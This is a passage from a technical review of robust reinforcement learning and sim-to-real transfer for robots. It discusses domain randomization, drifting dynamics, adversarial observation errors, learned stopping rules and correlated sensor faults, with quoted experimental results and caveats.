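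The methods did differ in a harder test. Cha and colleagues fitted the robot with feet that were 3 kg heavier and made contact differently, mounted extra batteries of about 3 kg each on its base, and had it walk across a gym mat 6 cm thick. All three policies trained with randomized parameters fell. Some policies trained with random forces crossed, while others fell or veered badly. All three network policies crossed.

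Cha and colleagues trained three policies per method but don't say how many times they ran each one. If three of six equally good policies fell, the chance that they were exactly the three from parameter randomization would be 1 in 20. The test also changed mass, feet and ground together, so it can't show which change caused the falls. Wider parameter ranges could have covered the extra mass, but the soft mat needed a contact model that the training simulator could vary. Neither this test nor the simulations isolated Stribeck friction or gear hysteresis.

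### Improving the simulator first

He and Xu recount that in 2018 Peng and colleagues randomized mass, friction, damping and latency, and the resulting policy pushed objects on a real robot without fine-tuning. That year, Tan and colleagues found that randomizing the dynamics was not enough for a walking quadruped. They had to improve the actuator model first, then randomize only the remaining uncertainty.

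A year later, Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the actuator formula in their simulator with a neural network that had learned how the motors respond, and kept rigid-body physics for the rest. Policies trained in this simulator worked on the ANYmal quadruped without further training and could get the robot back up after a fall. In both cases, the missing mechanism was part of how commands become joint torques, and widening the range of body masses or floor frictions could not have supplied it.

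*ASAP* (2025) learns a broader correction. It records a robot's motion and replays the same commands in the simulator, where the motion comes out differently. A second policy then learns an adjustment Δa that brings the two together:

next simulated state = f( current state, recorded command + Δa ).

The function f is the original simulator. Most of the second policy's rewards depend on how closely the simulated body's positions, rotations and speeds match the recording, and a penalty keeps the adjustment small. According to He and Xu, this method fine-tuned agile whole-body policies for the G1 humanoid.

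The correction moves the nominal model towards the real robot, which can make a small uncertainty set sufficient. But it acts through the commands, so it can only produce motions that some command could produce. The joints cannot directly reproduce an outside push on the robot's torso, which the random networks for TOCABI represent with a force on the body. The correction also reflects the conditions under which the data were recorded. Cha and colleagues add that these data are hard to collect before the robot has a policy that partly works.

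Designers can also calibrate the ranges without changing the simulator's structure. He and Xu describe SimOpt, which adjusts the distribution of parameters until simulated motion matches real motion, and BayRn, which adjusts it according to the policy's real return. Both can move the set closer to the real robot. If the simulator lacks a mechanism, however, the best parameters may be compromises. In the friction example, a damping coefficient of 6 with no constant friction gives the correct 3 Nm at 0.5 rad/s but gives 12 Nm at 2 rad/s, where the true value is 4 Nm.

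### Range errors and missing mechanisms

A failure on hardware can come from a parameter value outside the ranges or from a mechanism that the simulator lacks. It can also come from a condition inside the ranges where the policy performs badly, because training on the average allows that. The success rates alone don't distinguish these causes:

| Task | Randomized in training | Success in simulation | Success on hardware | Hardware episodes |
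| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing boxes | mass, friction, timing, tracking noise | 93% | 69% | 60 per test |
| Pushing boxes with uneven contents | the same, plus centre of mass | 68% | 32% | 60 per test |
| Turning a cube | appearance only | 99.2% | 76% | 25 |
| Steering two vehicles, four tasks | dynamics, ranges not stated | not stated | 35% | 40 |

In the box experiments, Iannotta and colleagues combined four boxes with three surfaces and ran five episodes on each combination. The boxes weighed between 276 and 824 g, inside the trained range of 100 to 1,000 g, so a wider mass range would not have helped. Iannotta and colleagues did not measure the real friction coefficients, so the experiment can't show whether the failure was a range error or came from a missing mechanism. It would be a range error if a surface's friction fell outside the trained range. Friction that varied across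 a surface, or a contact that behaved differently from the simulated one, would point to a missing mechanism.

Shcherba, Abel and colleagues (2026), in *Estimate, Don't Imitate*, trained a Panda arm to push a cube across a table to a chosen position and angle. Their policy succeeded in 99.2% of 1,000 simulated episodes and 19 of 25 real ones (76%). The 95% interval for the real rate is roughly 57–89%, so the drop is clear despite the small number of trials. A safety check stopped two further attempts, and counting those as failures lowers the real rate to 70.4%.

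Four of the six failed attempts ran out of time, and in the other two the arm pushed the cube out of the workspace. The successful real episodes took 78 steps on average, three times as many as in simulation. The same action turned the real cube too far or not far enough, especially when the policy pivoted it on a corner with the edge of the arm's wrist housing. Small errors in the contact geometry then made the arm repeat movements without progress. The polystyrene cube also wore down during the tests, and its corners became dented and round.

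Shcherba and colleagues randomized lighting, backgrounds and colours but no physical parameters, so their result can't show that physical randomization fails at this task. Ranges for friction and mass might have covered much of the turning error. Modelling the rounded corners would require a new simulator parameter for the cube's shape, not just a wider range for an existing one. The wear also continued between episodes, so a fixed correction to the shape would have become inaccurate as the tests went on.

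In *IDEA*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two ground vehicles that had to reach their goals without colliding. Domain randomization succeeded in 14 of 40 real runs and in none of the ten runs through a maze. Liu and colleagues suggest that the failures may come from dynamics that the simulator's parameters can't represent.

Their measurements also allow a simpler explanation, which is that the simulator's ranges may have been too narrow. The randomized policy's vehicles moved 13.4 cm on average when commanded to drive 20 cm, and 6.8 cm when commanded to drive 10 cm. Both movements fell short by about a third, as did reversing, while turns fell short by about 10%. Two constant factors, one for driving and one for turning, would reproduce most of these average errors. Wider ranges might have covered the shift if the simulator could vary those factors. Liu and colleagues don't state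 their ranges, so this explanation is untested.

Their own method reduced the shift instead of training for it. A feedback controller on each vehicle compared its actual movement with the intended one and corrected the difference, which brought the 20 cm command to 19.4 cm. Suppose every action ends, on average, within a distance ε of its simulated result, and a policy's simulated value changes by at most L per unit of distance. Liu and colleagues show that the policy's real and simulated values then differ by at most

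γLε / (1 − γ).

The controller cut the average error on a 20 cm command from 6.6 cm to 0.6 cm. The method succeeded in 36 of 40 runs, while two methods that adapt online succeeded in 21 and 20. But the method also changed the available actions and made the vehicles wait for each other at every step, so feedback may not account for the whole gain. The approach also needs a controller that can measure and correct the error, which would not be possible if a motor were already at its torque limit.

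The limits of randomization are clearer in cloth manipulation. He and Xu describe a 2018 study by Matas and colleagues that randomized both images and dynamics in training. The real robot succeeded about 90% of the time on its easiest cloth task, but only 40% of the time at diagonal folding and 47% at hanging. From this and three other studies of fabric, He and Xu conclude that changing what is transferred from simulation, such as by using a different kind of action, narrows the gap between simulation and reality more than heavier randomization does. The studies used different tasks and measures, so their results can't be used to rank the methods.

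### What wide ranges cost

The box experiments show why a designer can't make every range as wide as possible. When Iannotta and colleagues added an uncertain centre of mass, success in simulation fell from 93% to 68%, but only from 97% to 95% for a policy that received the true parameters. The new boxes were therefore almost as easy to push when the policy had their parameters, and most of the loss came from using one policy for every box without that information.

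Success also fell on hardware, from 69% to 32%. A policy that inferred the dynamics from recent movements reached 48% on the boxes with uneven contents. Randomizing the centre of mass covered a real difference between these boxes, but that alone did not produce a good policy.

For TOCABI, Cha and colleagues compared three widths. They trained in one simulator and tested in another, with the robot's nominal parameters:

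| Ranges | Example: link mass, relative to default | Forward speed error (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.345 |
| Chosen | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.201 |
| Wide | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.265 |

Widening the chosen ranges raised the error by about 32%. Narrowing them raised it even more, perhaps because the two simulators differed too much for a policy trained with little variety. Sideways and turning performance changed little, so the best width depended on the robot's task. Cha and colleagues changed all the ranges together, so it is unclear whether one range caused most of the loss.

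A designer can choose how wide to make each parameter's range. If the box's mass is known to within 50 g, there is no reason to train for 1 kg, and a reliable motor needs only a small range for its strength. Wide ranges are more useful for things that can change, such as the floor. Some designers instead let the ranges grow as the policy improves. He and Xu cite OpenAI's robot hand, which was trained this way to manipulate a physical Rubik's Cube. Growing the ranges gradually makes learning easier, but it doesn't add mechanisms that the simulator lacks.

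### How well the experiments support these diagnoses

He and Xu graded one claim about transfer from each of 185 papers. Their scale runs from E0, a demonstration without a comparison, to E4, a controlled comparison that also reports the number of trials or training runs and how much the results vary. At E3, the compared conditions differ only in what the robot transfers, but the paper does not report how much the results vary.

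Of the 185 claims, 130 reached E3 and only 15 reached E4. The 43 claims about transfer from simulation to reality were similar, with 31 at E3 and 3 at E4. In their corpus, He and Xu found no independent replication of any of these claims. They count a study as a replication if a group sharing no author with the original paper repeats its specific comparison under closely similar conditions.

These figures describe a selected collection of papers, and one person did most of the grading. They don't show what proportion of results in robotics as a whole are reliable. A low grade can also reflect incomplete reporting, since a team may have repeated an experiment without publishing the spread of its results.

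The hardware studies vary widely by the same standard. Iannotta and colleagues compared methods on the same boxes and reported the variation across three trained policies, so theirs is the best-documented comparison here. The vehicle study compared methods that differed in several ways at once. The cube study tested a single policy on hardware. The G1 study's hardware tests compared two kinds of command but included no alternative to randomization.

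Even an E4 comparison may not identify the cause of a failure. For example, it can show that random networks beat randomized parameters on a mat without showing whether wider parameter ranges would have worked as well. To find the cause, a designer could record the failed runs and fit the simulator's existing parameters to them. If one setting also predicts new motions at other speeds and loads, the simulator already has the necessary mechanism, and the designer can check whether the ranges included that setting. If every setting leaves the same kind of error, something is missing from the simulator. The studies of TOCABI, the boxes, the cube and the vehicles do not report such a test, and none of them retrained a failed policy with wider physical ranges and tried it again on the robot.

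## Dynamics that change during deployment

Domain randomization usually fixes a mass or a friction coefficient for a whole episode, but real machines change while they run. Suppose a motor has to swing up a pendulum and balance it, and the designer's model gives the bob a mass of 1 kg. The real dynamics can depart from the model in four ways:

| Behaviour of the kernel | Example | What the agent can learn from past movements |
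| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown but fixed | The bob weighs 1.4 kg from the start | The mass, more precisely with every step |
| Redrawn at every step | Gusts push the bob with a new force each time | Nothing about the next step |
| Drifting | The bob slowly wears away | Roughly the current mass, if the movements are recent |
| Changing abruptly | A piece of the bob breaks off in mid-swing | The mass, until the break |

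A list of possible masses doesn't distinguish these cases. The designer also has to specify when the mass may change and by how much.

### When timing affects the worst case

Grand-Clément compares an adversary that commits to one kernel with an adversary that can pick a new kernel from the same set at every step. The robust value is the same in both cases if the set is compact and sa-rectangular, or if it is compact, convex and s-rectangular. Against a stationary policy, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP, so it gains nothing from changing its choice between visits to a state.

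In early work, Nilim and El Ghaoui solved the game in which the transition kernel can change between steps, rather than the one in which it stays fixed. For their rectangular uncertainty sets, the two games have the same value if the problem is discounted and has an infinite horizon, so solving the first also gives the value of the second.

It also means that a designer can't use such a set to specify that the mass is constant. Even a fixed kernel can give the bob a different mass in each state, so that its mass changes during every swing. For example, the bob can be heavy while the motor lifts it and light near the top, where the same torque makes it overshoot.

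Timing matters more in coupled sets. For the drone that flies out and back, the rectangular relaxation lowered the worst-case probability of completing the trip from 0.16 to 0.04. The lower figure is too pessimistic if the wind is steady, but exact if the wind can change direction between the legs.

The worst case also depends on what the adversary knows when it chooses. The drone that starts on either of two routes with equal probability succeeds half the time if the adversary must set the wind before it learns the route, but only 20% of the time if the adversary can set the wind afterwards. Grand-Clément proves that an adversary that sees the current state before each choice can do as much harm with a coupled set as with its s-rectangular relaxation. If it also sees the action, it can do as much harm as with the sa-rectangular relaxation. Real wind doesn't respond to the drone's route,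 so an adversary that sets the wind before it learns the route is a better model of weather. This adversary's best strategy is harder to compute, because the adversary has to act on a belief about where the drone is.

Even this weaker adversary can get around a constraint that ties the transition probabilities of different states together. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent with a single action moves between two states and earns a reward of 1 whenever it stays in place. Every kernel in the set gives both states the same probability of leading to the first state. At γ = 0.9, the return under any fixed kernel is at least about 4.99. An adversary that alternates between sending the agent to the second state and to the first can make it switch states at every step, which reduces the return to 0.

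### What memory gains and risks

If one fixed cause affects many transitions, the early ones reveal what the later ones will be. A stationary policy can't use this information. The earlier example of two kernels that swap a good and a bad action shows how much is at stake. The table gives the guaranteed returns of three policies at γ = 0.9:

| When the kernels can swap | Choose at random every time | Learn from the first try, then never change | Repeat after success, switch after failure |
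| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 2.37 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Once, at the worst moment | 2.37 | 0.45 | 3.56 |
| Before every choice | 2.37 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If the kernel can change once, the agent has to keep learning, and if it does, it loses only one more reward. If the kernel can change before every choice, memory is harmful because the adversary can predict what the agent has learned and change the kernel to make it wrong. Grand-Clément shows that no policy can guarantee more reward than random choice in this case.

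How much memory an agent needs depends on the noise. Suppose the pendulum's bob hangs on a light 1 m rod and the motor applies a torque of 2 Nm in steps of 0.05 seconds. Gravity's effect on the speed doesn't depend on the mass, but the torque adds 0.1 rad/s per step for a 1 kg bob and 0.071 rad/s for a 1.4 kg bob. If random disturbances change the speed by about 0.03 rad/s per step, a single step is weak evidence of the mass. Averaging over 16 steps, or 0.8 seconds, identifies the right mass about 97% of the time.

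If the mass then jumps from one value to the other, the average over the last 16 steps will favour the old mass for about eight more steps. Averaging over fewer steps would detect the jump sooner but cause more errors while the mass stays the same.

### A limit on the speed of change

*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin et al., 2024) describes drift with a parametric set. A parameter ψ, such as a pendulum's mass and rod length, determines the transition kernel and can change by at most L per step. The parameter is fixed when L is 0, while an L as large as the parameter's whole range lets the adversary choose any value in the range at every step.

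The worst case now depends on the current value of ψ, so Zouitine and colleagues add ψ to the state. The adversary's move is the change b, and the Bellman equation becomes

v(s, ψ) = max over π(s, ψ) of min over |b| ≤ L of E[ r(s, a) + γv(s′, ψ + b) ],

where the policy draws a, and the kernel with parameter ψ + b draws s′. Repeated updates converge to a unique solution, as they do in an ordinary robust MDP.

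The resulting policy requires the parameter ψ as an input, but a real robot usually can't measure it. Zouitine and colleagues therefore test three versions. The oracle version receives the true parameter. The stacked version receives the previous state and action, from which it may be able to infer the parameter. The plain version receives only the current state.

Without ψ, an optimal stationary policy may not exist and the updates may not converge. Zouitine and colleagues prove only a bound on how much the robust return changes per step, and the bound is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, if the next-state probabilities change by a total of 0.001 per step, the bound allows the return to change by 9.9 per step. The return can't exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative after about ten steps.

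Zouitine and colleagues used five simulated robots (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker), each with three uncertain parameters scaled to range from 0 to 1. They added the drift limit to M2TD3, a method that trains a policy against the worst parameters it can find and lets those parameters change freely at every step. For comparison, they trained policies with ordinary M2TD3, domain randomization and TD3, a standard algorithm that uses only the default parameters. They trained each method with ten random seeds.

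To test a policy under drift, they trained a new adversary to lower its return with L = 0.001. Over 1,000 steps, the usual length of an episode in these tasks, a parameter could cross its whole range. They also tested each policy on a grid of 1,000 fixed parameter settings. On the scale in the table, TD3 scores 0 and ordinary M2TD3 scores 1, and the figures after ± show the spread across seeds:

| Method | Worst slow drift | Worst fixed setting | Average fixed setting |
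| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M2TD3 with drift limit, plain | 2.90 ± 0.40 | 1.02 ± 0.68 | 2.91 ± 0.73 |
| M2TD3 with drift limit, stacked | 2.10 ± 0.55 | 0.58 ± 0.85 | 2.23 ± 0.63 |
| M2TD3 with drift limit, oracle | 3.07 ± 0.81 | 0.39 ± 0.97 | 3.12 ± 0.45 |
| Domain randomization | 1.47 ± 0.54 | 0.52 ± 1.16 | 1.68 ± 0.72 |
| Ordinary M2TD3 | 1.00 ± 0.58 | 1.00 ± 1.01 | 1.00 ± 0.59 |

Under slow drift, the plain version clearly outperformed domain randomization and ordinary M2TD3. Its score of 2.9 means that its gain in return over TD3 was 2.9 times M2TD3's gain. Hopper and Humanoid account for much of the difference, and domain randomization did slightly better on Ant. The base algorithm also mattered. When Zouitine and colleagues added the same drift limit to robust adversarial reinforcement learning, the score was 1.46, about the same as for domain randomization.

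In the worst fixed setting, the plain version and ordinary M2TD3 performed about equally on average, and the spreads are too large to show a small difference. But the plain version failed on Ant, where it scored −0.06 and so was no more robust than TD3.

The stacked version did worse under drift than the plain one, despite having more information. The difference comes from Humanoid, where the stacked version scored −1.42 and the plain version 4.02. Averaged over the other four robots, the plain version scored 2.62, the stacked version 2.98 and the oracle 3.41, so the extra information seems to have helped there.

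The adversary in the drift test had the same limit L as in training, so the test shows how much the limit helps when it is correct. Zouitine and colleagues also let the parameters take random steps of up to 0.1, a hundred times the training limit, and the policies trained with the limit again did best. But random steps partly cancel out, so this test doesn't resemble a sudden break.

A drift limit excludes breaks almost by definition. A break can move a parameter from 0.2 to 0.9 in one step, but the adversary needs 700 steps to make that change if the limit is L = 0.001 per step. Raising L to 0.7 would include the break, but it would also let the parameter jump back and forth at every step.

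A counter like the one that capped the number of degraded steps would fit better. The designer would record in the state whether the break has happened and allow the adversary a single jump of any size. This at most doubles the number of states. The agent would still have to find out whether the pendulum has broken.

### Disturbances that persist from step to step

*Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) puts a similar limit on disturbances to the agent's observations or commands. Each disturbance has a maximum size ε and can change by only about ε/5 from one step to the next. A strong wind from one side therefore can't become a strong wind from the other side a moment later.

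Liang and colleagues' method, GRAD, builds up one collection of agents and one of adversaries, and trains each new policy against a mixture from the opposing collection. They prove that this leads to an approximate equilibrium if the horizon and the number of actions are finite. The proof doesn't cover their test robots, which choose from a continuous range of actions.

GRAD was tested on the same five types of simulated robot, and each reported result is from the median of ten policies trained for that setting. Under linked disturbances to the observations, GRAD's average return was 45% higher than that of the strongest competitor. Under disturbances to Humanoid's actions, its advantage was 17% when the disturbances were not linked and 40% when they were. But GRAD trained for 10 or 20 million steps, depending on the robot, while the competing methods based on alternating training had only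 2 or 10 million, so some of the advantage may come from longer training.

In the experiments, a trained adversary did more damage to WocaR-PPO, one of the competing methods, under a tight limit than under looser ones. Linking the disturbances more tightly only takes options away from the adversary, so it can't make the true worst case worse. The adversary had evidently failed to find the worst disturbances under the looser limits. A return measured against a trained adversary is therefore only an upper bound on the worst-case return. The same caution applies to the drift scores of Zouitine and colleagues, although they checked that their adversaries had stopped improving.

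Liang and colleagues also changed some physical parameters and kept them fixed during the test. With a stiffer leg joint, Hopper earned 2,692 under GRAD and 2,359 under the better of two competing methods. When the range of its back actuator was changed, HalfCheetah's return under GRAD fell from 6,047 to 1,369. GRAD still did better than the competing methods, but training against linked disturbances gave little protection from that change.

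### Sudden changes in the middle of a task

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests sudden, lasting changes with 8,000 pairs of simulated robot-arm runs. Both runs in a pair have the same task and starting state, and the robot performs the same actions until its gripper first comes close to a chosen object. Then one run continues as before, and the other undergoes one of eight events, such as a moved target, a shifted camera, the onset of sensor noise or a new obstacle. Any difference in success between the two runs therefore comes from the event.

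The success rates of all fourteen policies tested fell after the events, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Each policy failed 20.8% to 56.1% of the tasks with an event that it had solved without one. Even the most successful policy, MolmoAct2, fell from 80.3% to 66.9%.

Few of these events change the transition kernel. A shifted camera and sensor noise affect observations. A moved target is a single unusual change of state, if the state includes the target's position. The new obstacle comes closest to changing the dynamics, because it blocks movements that were possible before, but it lowered the policies' scores by only 1.8 to 8.3 points. Moving the target or its destination lowered them by 21.2 to 52.4 points. No event changed a mass, a friction coefficient or a motor's strength, so the benchmark doesn't show how these policies would perform with a broken part. The policies are general-purpose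 models that act on images and instructions, and the benchmark includes no method that optimises for a worst case.

A further experiment separates the effect of the changed conditions from the effect of the timing. Zhang and colleagues ran three policies on 1,000 tasks with the original camera position, with a shifted camera from the start, and with the same shift in mid-task. The table gives the success rates:

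| Policy | Original camera | Shifted from the start | Shifted in mid-task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

The sudden shift did less harm than the permanent one, probably because the robot had already made progress in the original view. But the change itself caused the failure in 84 cases, where a policy succeeded with the original camera and with the shift from the start, yet failed when the shift came mid-task.

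Slow reactions explain only part of the losses. Many of the policies plan several actions at once and carry them out before they process another image. Zhang and colleagues recorded the delay between an event and the next processed image for six policies, and the averages ranged from 2 to 7.5 actions. In 13 of the 84 cases, the policy had no old actions left to execute. Zhang and colleagues also varied how often four of the policies received a new image, and events lowered success by at least 11.1 percentage points in all 18 settings. X-VLA did better after an event when it received fewer images, succeeding in 10.8% of tasks with a new image every two actions and in 39.2% with one every 16.

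### Estimating the current dynamics

An agent can respond to a change in dynamics by estimating the current kernel from recent transitions. Rapid motor adaptation, a method for legged robots, does this with a network that estimates the robot's current conditions from its recent states and actions and passes the estimate to the walking policy. Iannotta and colleagues used the same idea in their box-pushing experiments.

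*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) shows why a policy that looks only at the current state can't do as well, however much data it trains on. Suppose two environments require different actions in the same state, and the wrong action loses at least δ in each. A policy that takes one of these actions with probability x loses at least (1 − x)δ in the environment where that action is right and at least xδ in the other, so it loses at least δ/2 in one of them.

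In Han and Feng's method, an encoder network turns each transition into a Gaussian estimate of a hidden variable that describes the environment. The policy receives the product of these estimates. The agent also learns the whole distribution of future rewards and costs, so it can act cautiously while the estimate is poor and accept more risk as it improves. Han and Feng train the agent only in simulators with random parameters and assume that the real environment is unknown but fixed.

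Multiplying the estimates builds in that assumption, because the product doesn't depend on the order of the transitions. If a piece of the pendulum's bob breaks off, transitions from before the break count as much as those from after it. The width of the product depends on the number of estimates and their widths, but not on whether they agree. Suppose half of the transitions indicate a mass of 1 kg and the other half 0.5 kg, with equal widths. The combined estimate is then 0.75 kg, with the same confidence as if every transition had indicated 0.75 kg. An agent that takes more risk as its confidence grows could then be least cautious when its estimate is wrong.

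Using only the latest transitions would shorten this period of false confidence but make the estimate less precise the rest of the time. The encoder also learns only in simulation, so its estimates may be meaningless if the change involves a mechanism the simulator lacks.

### Stopping in unfamiliar conditions

An agent can also stop, or hand over to someone else, when it can no longer rely on its training to choose an action. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) develops a rule for this that assumes nothing about the size or form of the shift, so the designer doesn't need an uncertainty set. The agent learns to imitate an expert from demonstrations in the training environment, which include the expert's actions, and records from the test environment, which include only the states the expert visited.

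In the simplest version, the algorithm finds policies that agree with every demonstration. It runs one of them and uses the test records to select a few others as validators. The agent stops at the first state where a validator would act differently, because the demonstrations don't determine which action is right there. If the policies are stochastic, the algorithm adds up the differences between their action probabilities and stops when the sum passes a threshold.

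Goel and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the agent rarely stops in the training environment and its cost before stopping in the test environment is close to the expert's. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, their explicit bound requires about 8.4 million demonstrations and as many test records to keep the stopping rate below 5% and the extra cost below 5% of the maximum cost. The guarantee doesn't apply to their experiments because they used 30 demonstrations and an approximate version of the algorithm.

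In one experiment, the test pendulum was 40% heavier than the training pendulum, and an expert that could control both took over whenever the agent stopped. Handing control to the expert closed 99.8% of the gap in return between the agent and the expert. With the training pendulum, the agent stopped in only 2.4% of episodes. On a two-legged walker whose motors had 40% of their normal torque, the method closed 51% of the gap.

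These figures measure how well the rule detects trouble, because the expert takes over once it does. An agent that handed over at the start of every test episode would close the whole gap. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't limit how often the agent stops after deployment, and that the expert must be able to take over at any moment without penalty.

The rule worked less well when the shift was mild. With the walker's motors at 60% of their torque, or in wind, it closed only 11–14% of the gap. After a single shove at the start of an episode, it closed none, because the later states resembled those in training. The validators respond to unfamiliar states, not to the dynamics, so they should still agree if a pendulum with a new mass passes through the same angles and speeds as the old one.

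The method also needs records of the expert acting in the test environment, made before deployment. For a pendulum that wears out, the designer could record the expert on an old pendulum. For one that breaks, someone would have to foresee the break and record the expert on a pendulum with the same damage. Stopping must also be safe, but a pendulum balancing upright will fall if its motor stops.

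## Sensor faults that persist or occur together

An agent that estimates its current dynamics or stops in unfamiliar states relies on its sensors to measure its state correctly. For example, a delivery drone might measure its height with a lidar (a laser rangefinder) and cut its motors when the height reads zero. If the lidar reads zero at 66 m, the drone cuts its motors and falls.

Let s be the true state and ν(s) the state that the sensors report. The drone then moves to s′ with probability

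sum over a of π(ν(s), a) × P(s, a, s′).

Like other observation shifts, sensor faults leave the transition kernel P unchanged and affect the system only through the policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) therefore warns against confusing robustness to observation errors with a robust MDP's robustness to changes in transition probabilities.

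### A small error in every reading

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, define the state-adversarial MDP. It adds to an ordinary MDP a set B(s) of readings that an adversary may show the agent when the true state is s. For the drone, B(s) could contain every height within 0.5 m of the true one. The worst-case value of a fixed policy π is the solution of

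v(s) = min over o in B(s) of [ sum over a, s′ of π(o, a) P(s, a, s′) ( r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) ) ].

Repeated sweeps find this solution, as they do for a rectangular set, because the adversary again chooses separately at each state. Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary always shows the same false reading in the same state. This doesn't weaken the adversary if the policy uses only the current reading, just as being limited to one fixed kernel doesn't weaken it in a rectangular set.

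Finding the best policy is harder. A drone can get a reading of 0.5 m when it is on the ground or hovering at 1 m. A policy that cuts the motors at this reading does well on the ground and badly in the air. Zhang and colleagues prove that a randomised policy can beat every deterministic one, and that among policies that use only the current reading, there may be none that is best from every state.

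They also bound the loss that false readings can cause. It is at most α times the largest TV distance between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at a reading allowed there, where

α = 2 × (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) × the largest absolute reward.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, α is 182. The return can't exceed 10, so the bound is informative only if the TV distance stays below about 0.055. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalise policies in training for acting differently at neighbouring readings. This made policies much more robust to strong attacks in tests on ten simulated environments. The penalty suits steering, where a slightly different position should call for a slightly different action, but is less suited to landing because the right action changes abruptly when the drone touches the ground.

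### Five kinds of fault

Suppose the drone descends from 66 m at 1 m/s, and B(s) allows errors of up to 0.5 m. Whether this set contains a fault depends on how the lidar fails:

| Fault | Reported height | Size of the error | Inside the set? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | True height plus a new random error each time | About 0.1 m | Almost always |
| Bias | True height plus a constant offset | The offset | If the offset is at most 0.5 m |
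| Freezing | The height at which the lidar froze | Grows by 1 m every second | For the first half-second |
| Dropout | Zero | The whole height, at first 66 m | Only in the last half-metre |
| Stale data | The height a moment ago | 0.3 m for a delay of 0.3 s | For delays of up to 0.5 s |

A small bound on the error in each sensor reading excludes most serious faults, because their errors start large or grow past the bound. GRAD also limits how fast a disturbance can change, but it still excludes these faults because it keeps the bound on size.

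Widening the bound to 66 m would include the dropout, but the adversary could then make the lidar report a different, almost arbitrary height at every step, ten times a second. In the worst case, the lidar readings would carry no information, and the robust policy would have to land the drone as if it had no lidar.

Small errors do more harm if they persist. Suppose a robot estimates its position by adding up ten speed readings per second, each wrong by about 0.1 m/s. After 100 seconds, independent random errors typically put the estimate about 0.3 m off, while a constant error of the same size puts it 10 m off. In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (Ziegler, Özen and colleagues, 2026), a constant error of 0.3 rad/s (about 17° per second) in the gyroscope that measures turning prevented a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2, from walking as commanded in all 16 episodes.

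A faulty sensor can hurt performance even when the task doesn't need that sensor. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) trained policies for five simulated robots with SAC, a standard algorithm, then corrupted one reading with noise, a constant zero or a constant large value. Performance fell quickly. Simple oscillators that moved the joints in a fixed rhythm, without any sensors, still made the robots walk reasonably well. A SAC policy trained with noise on that reading learned to ignore it. This works because the robot can walk without the reading, but it would be a poor solution for a drone that has to know its height.

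### A fault the agent cannot see

A partially observable MDP can represent lasting sensor faults by using a state (s, f), where s is the physical state and f is the condition of the sensors. The fault state f has its own transition probabilities. The agent receives a reading o with probability O(o | s, f) but never observes f. Faults last a long time if f rarely changes, and several sensors fail together if they depend on the same f.

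Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, simulated sensors that measure the queue in each lane at a junction. In one scenario, a working sensor has a 1% chance of failing at each step, and a failed one has a 5% chance of recovering. Each sensor is therefore out of order one sixth of the time (0.01/(0.01 + 0.05)), and a failure lasts 20 steps on average. A failed sensor reports an empty lane.

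Successive readings give evidence about whether the sensor has failed. Suppose a lane is really empty 20% of the time, independently at each step. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the sensor has failed is 50% after one reading of zero, 82% after two in a row, and 95% after three. One reading above zero shows that the sensor is working. A policy that uses only the current reading has to treat every zero alike.

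The best policy depends on the agent's belief, which is the probability of each pair (s, f) given everything the agent has observed. This makes exact planning intractable in general. With ten sensors that can fail separately, there are also 1,024 such pairs for every physical state.

Zhang and colleagues object that a partially observable MDP has fixed observation probabilities, so it can't express a worst case. A designer who doesn't know how long faults last could put an uncertainty set around the probability that a fault clears, for instance 0.5–5% per step, and maximise the worst-case return over that set. This set would be much narrower than one that allows any reading at any time, but optimising over it adds a second minimisation to a problem that is already hard.

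### Several sensors and one cause

Suppose the drone has two height sensors, each of which fails in 1% of flights. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail in 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, of flights. Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables both. That cause occurs in 0.1% of flights, and each sensor also fails separately in about 0.9%. Both then fail in about

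0.1% + 0.9% × 0.9% = 0.108%

of flights, almost eleven times as many. Separate maintenance records for each sensor would not reveal the difference.

| Number of sensors | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if a tenth share a cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.100% |

Adding a third sensor makes total failure a hundred times less likely if the sensors fail independently. If the common cause disables the third sensor too, adding that sensor reduces the risk of total failure by only about 7%.

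Capping the number of failed sensors at one would exclude the joint failure, just as the cap on degraded steps excluded the low battery. Multiplying the sensors' separate failure probabilities and discarding combinations below a cut-off of 0.05% would also exclude it, because the product is below the cut-off even though the true joint probability is above it.

Common causes of this kind occur on real roads. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a report by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers nine crashes, one fatal, of Teslas using the FSD driver-assistance system. FSD relies only on cameras, and glare or airborne dust can impair several of them at once. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and added software to detect degraded vision. In these crashes, FSD either did not detect that its view was impaired or did not warn the driver until immediately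 before the crash. Tesla concluded that a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine.

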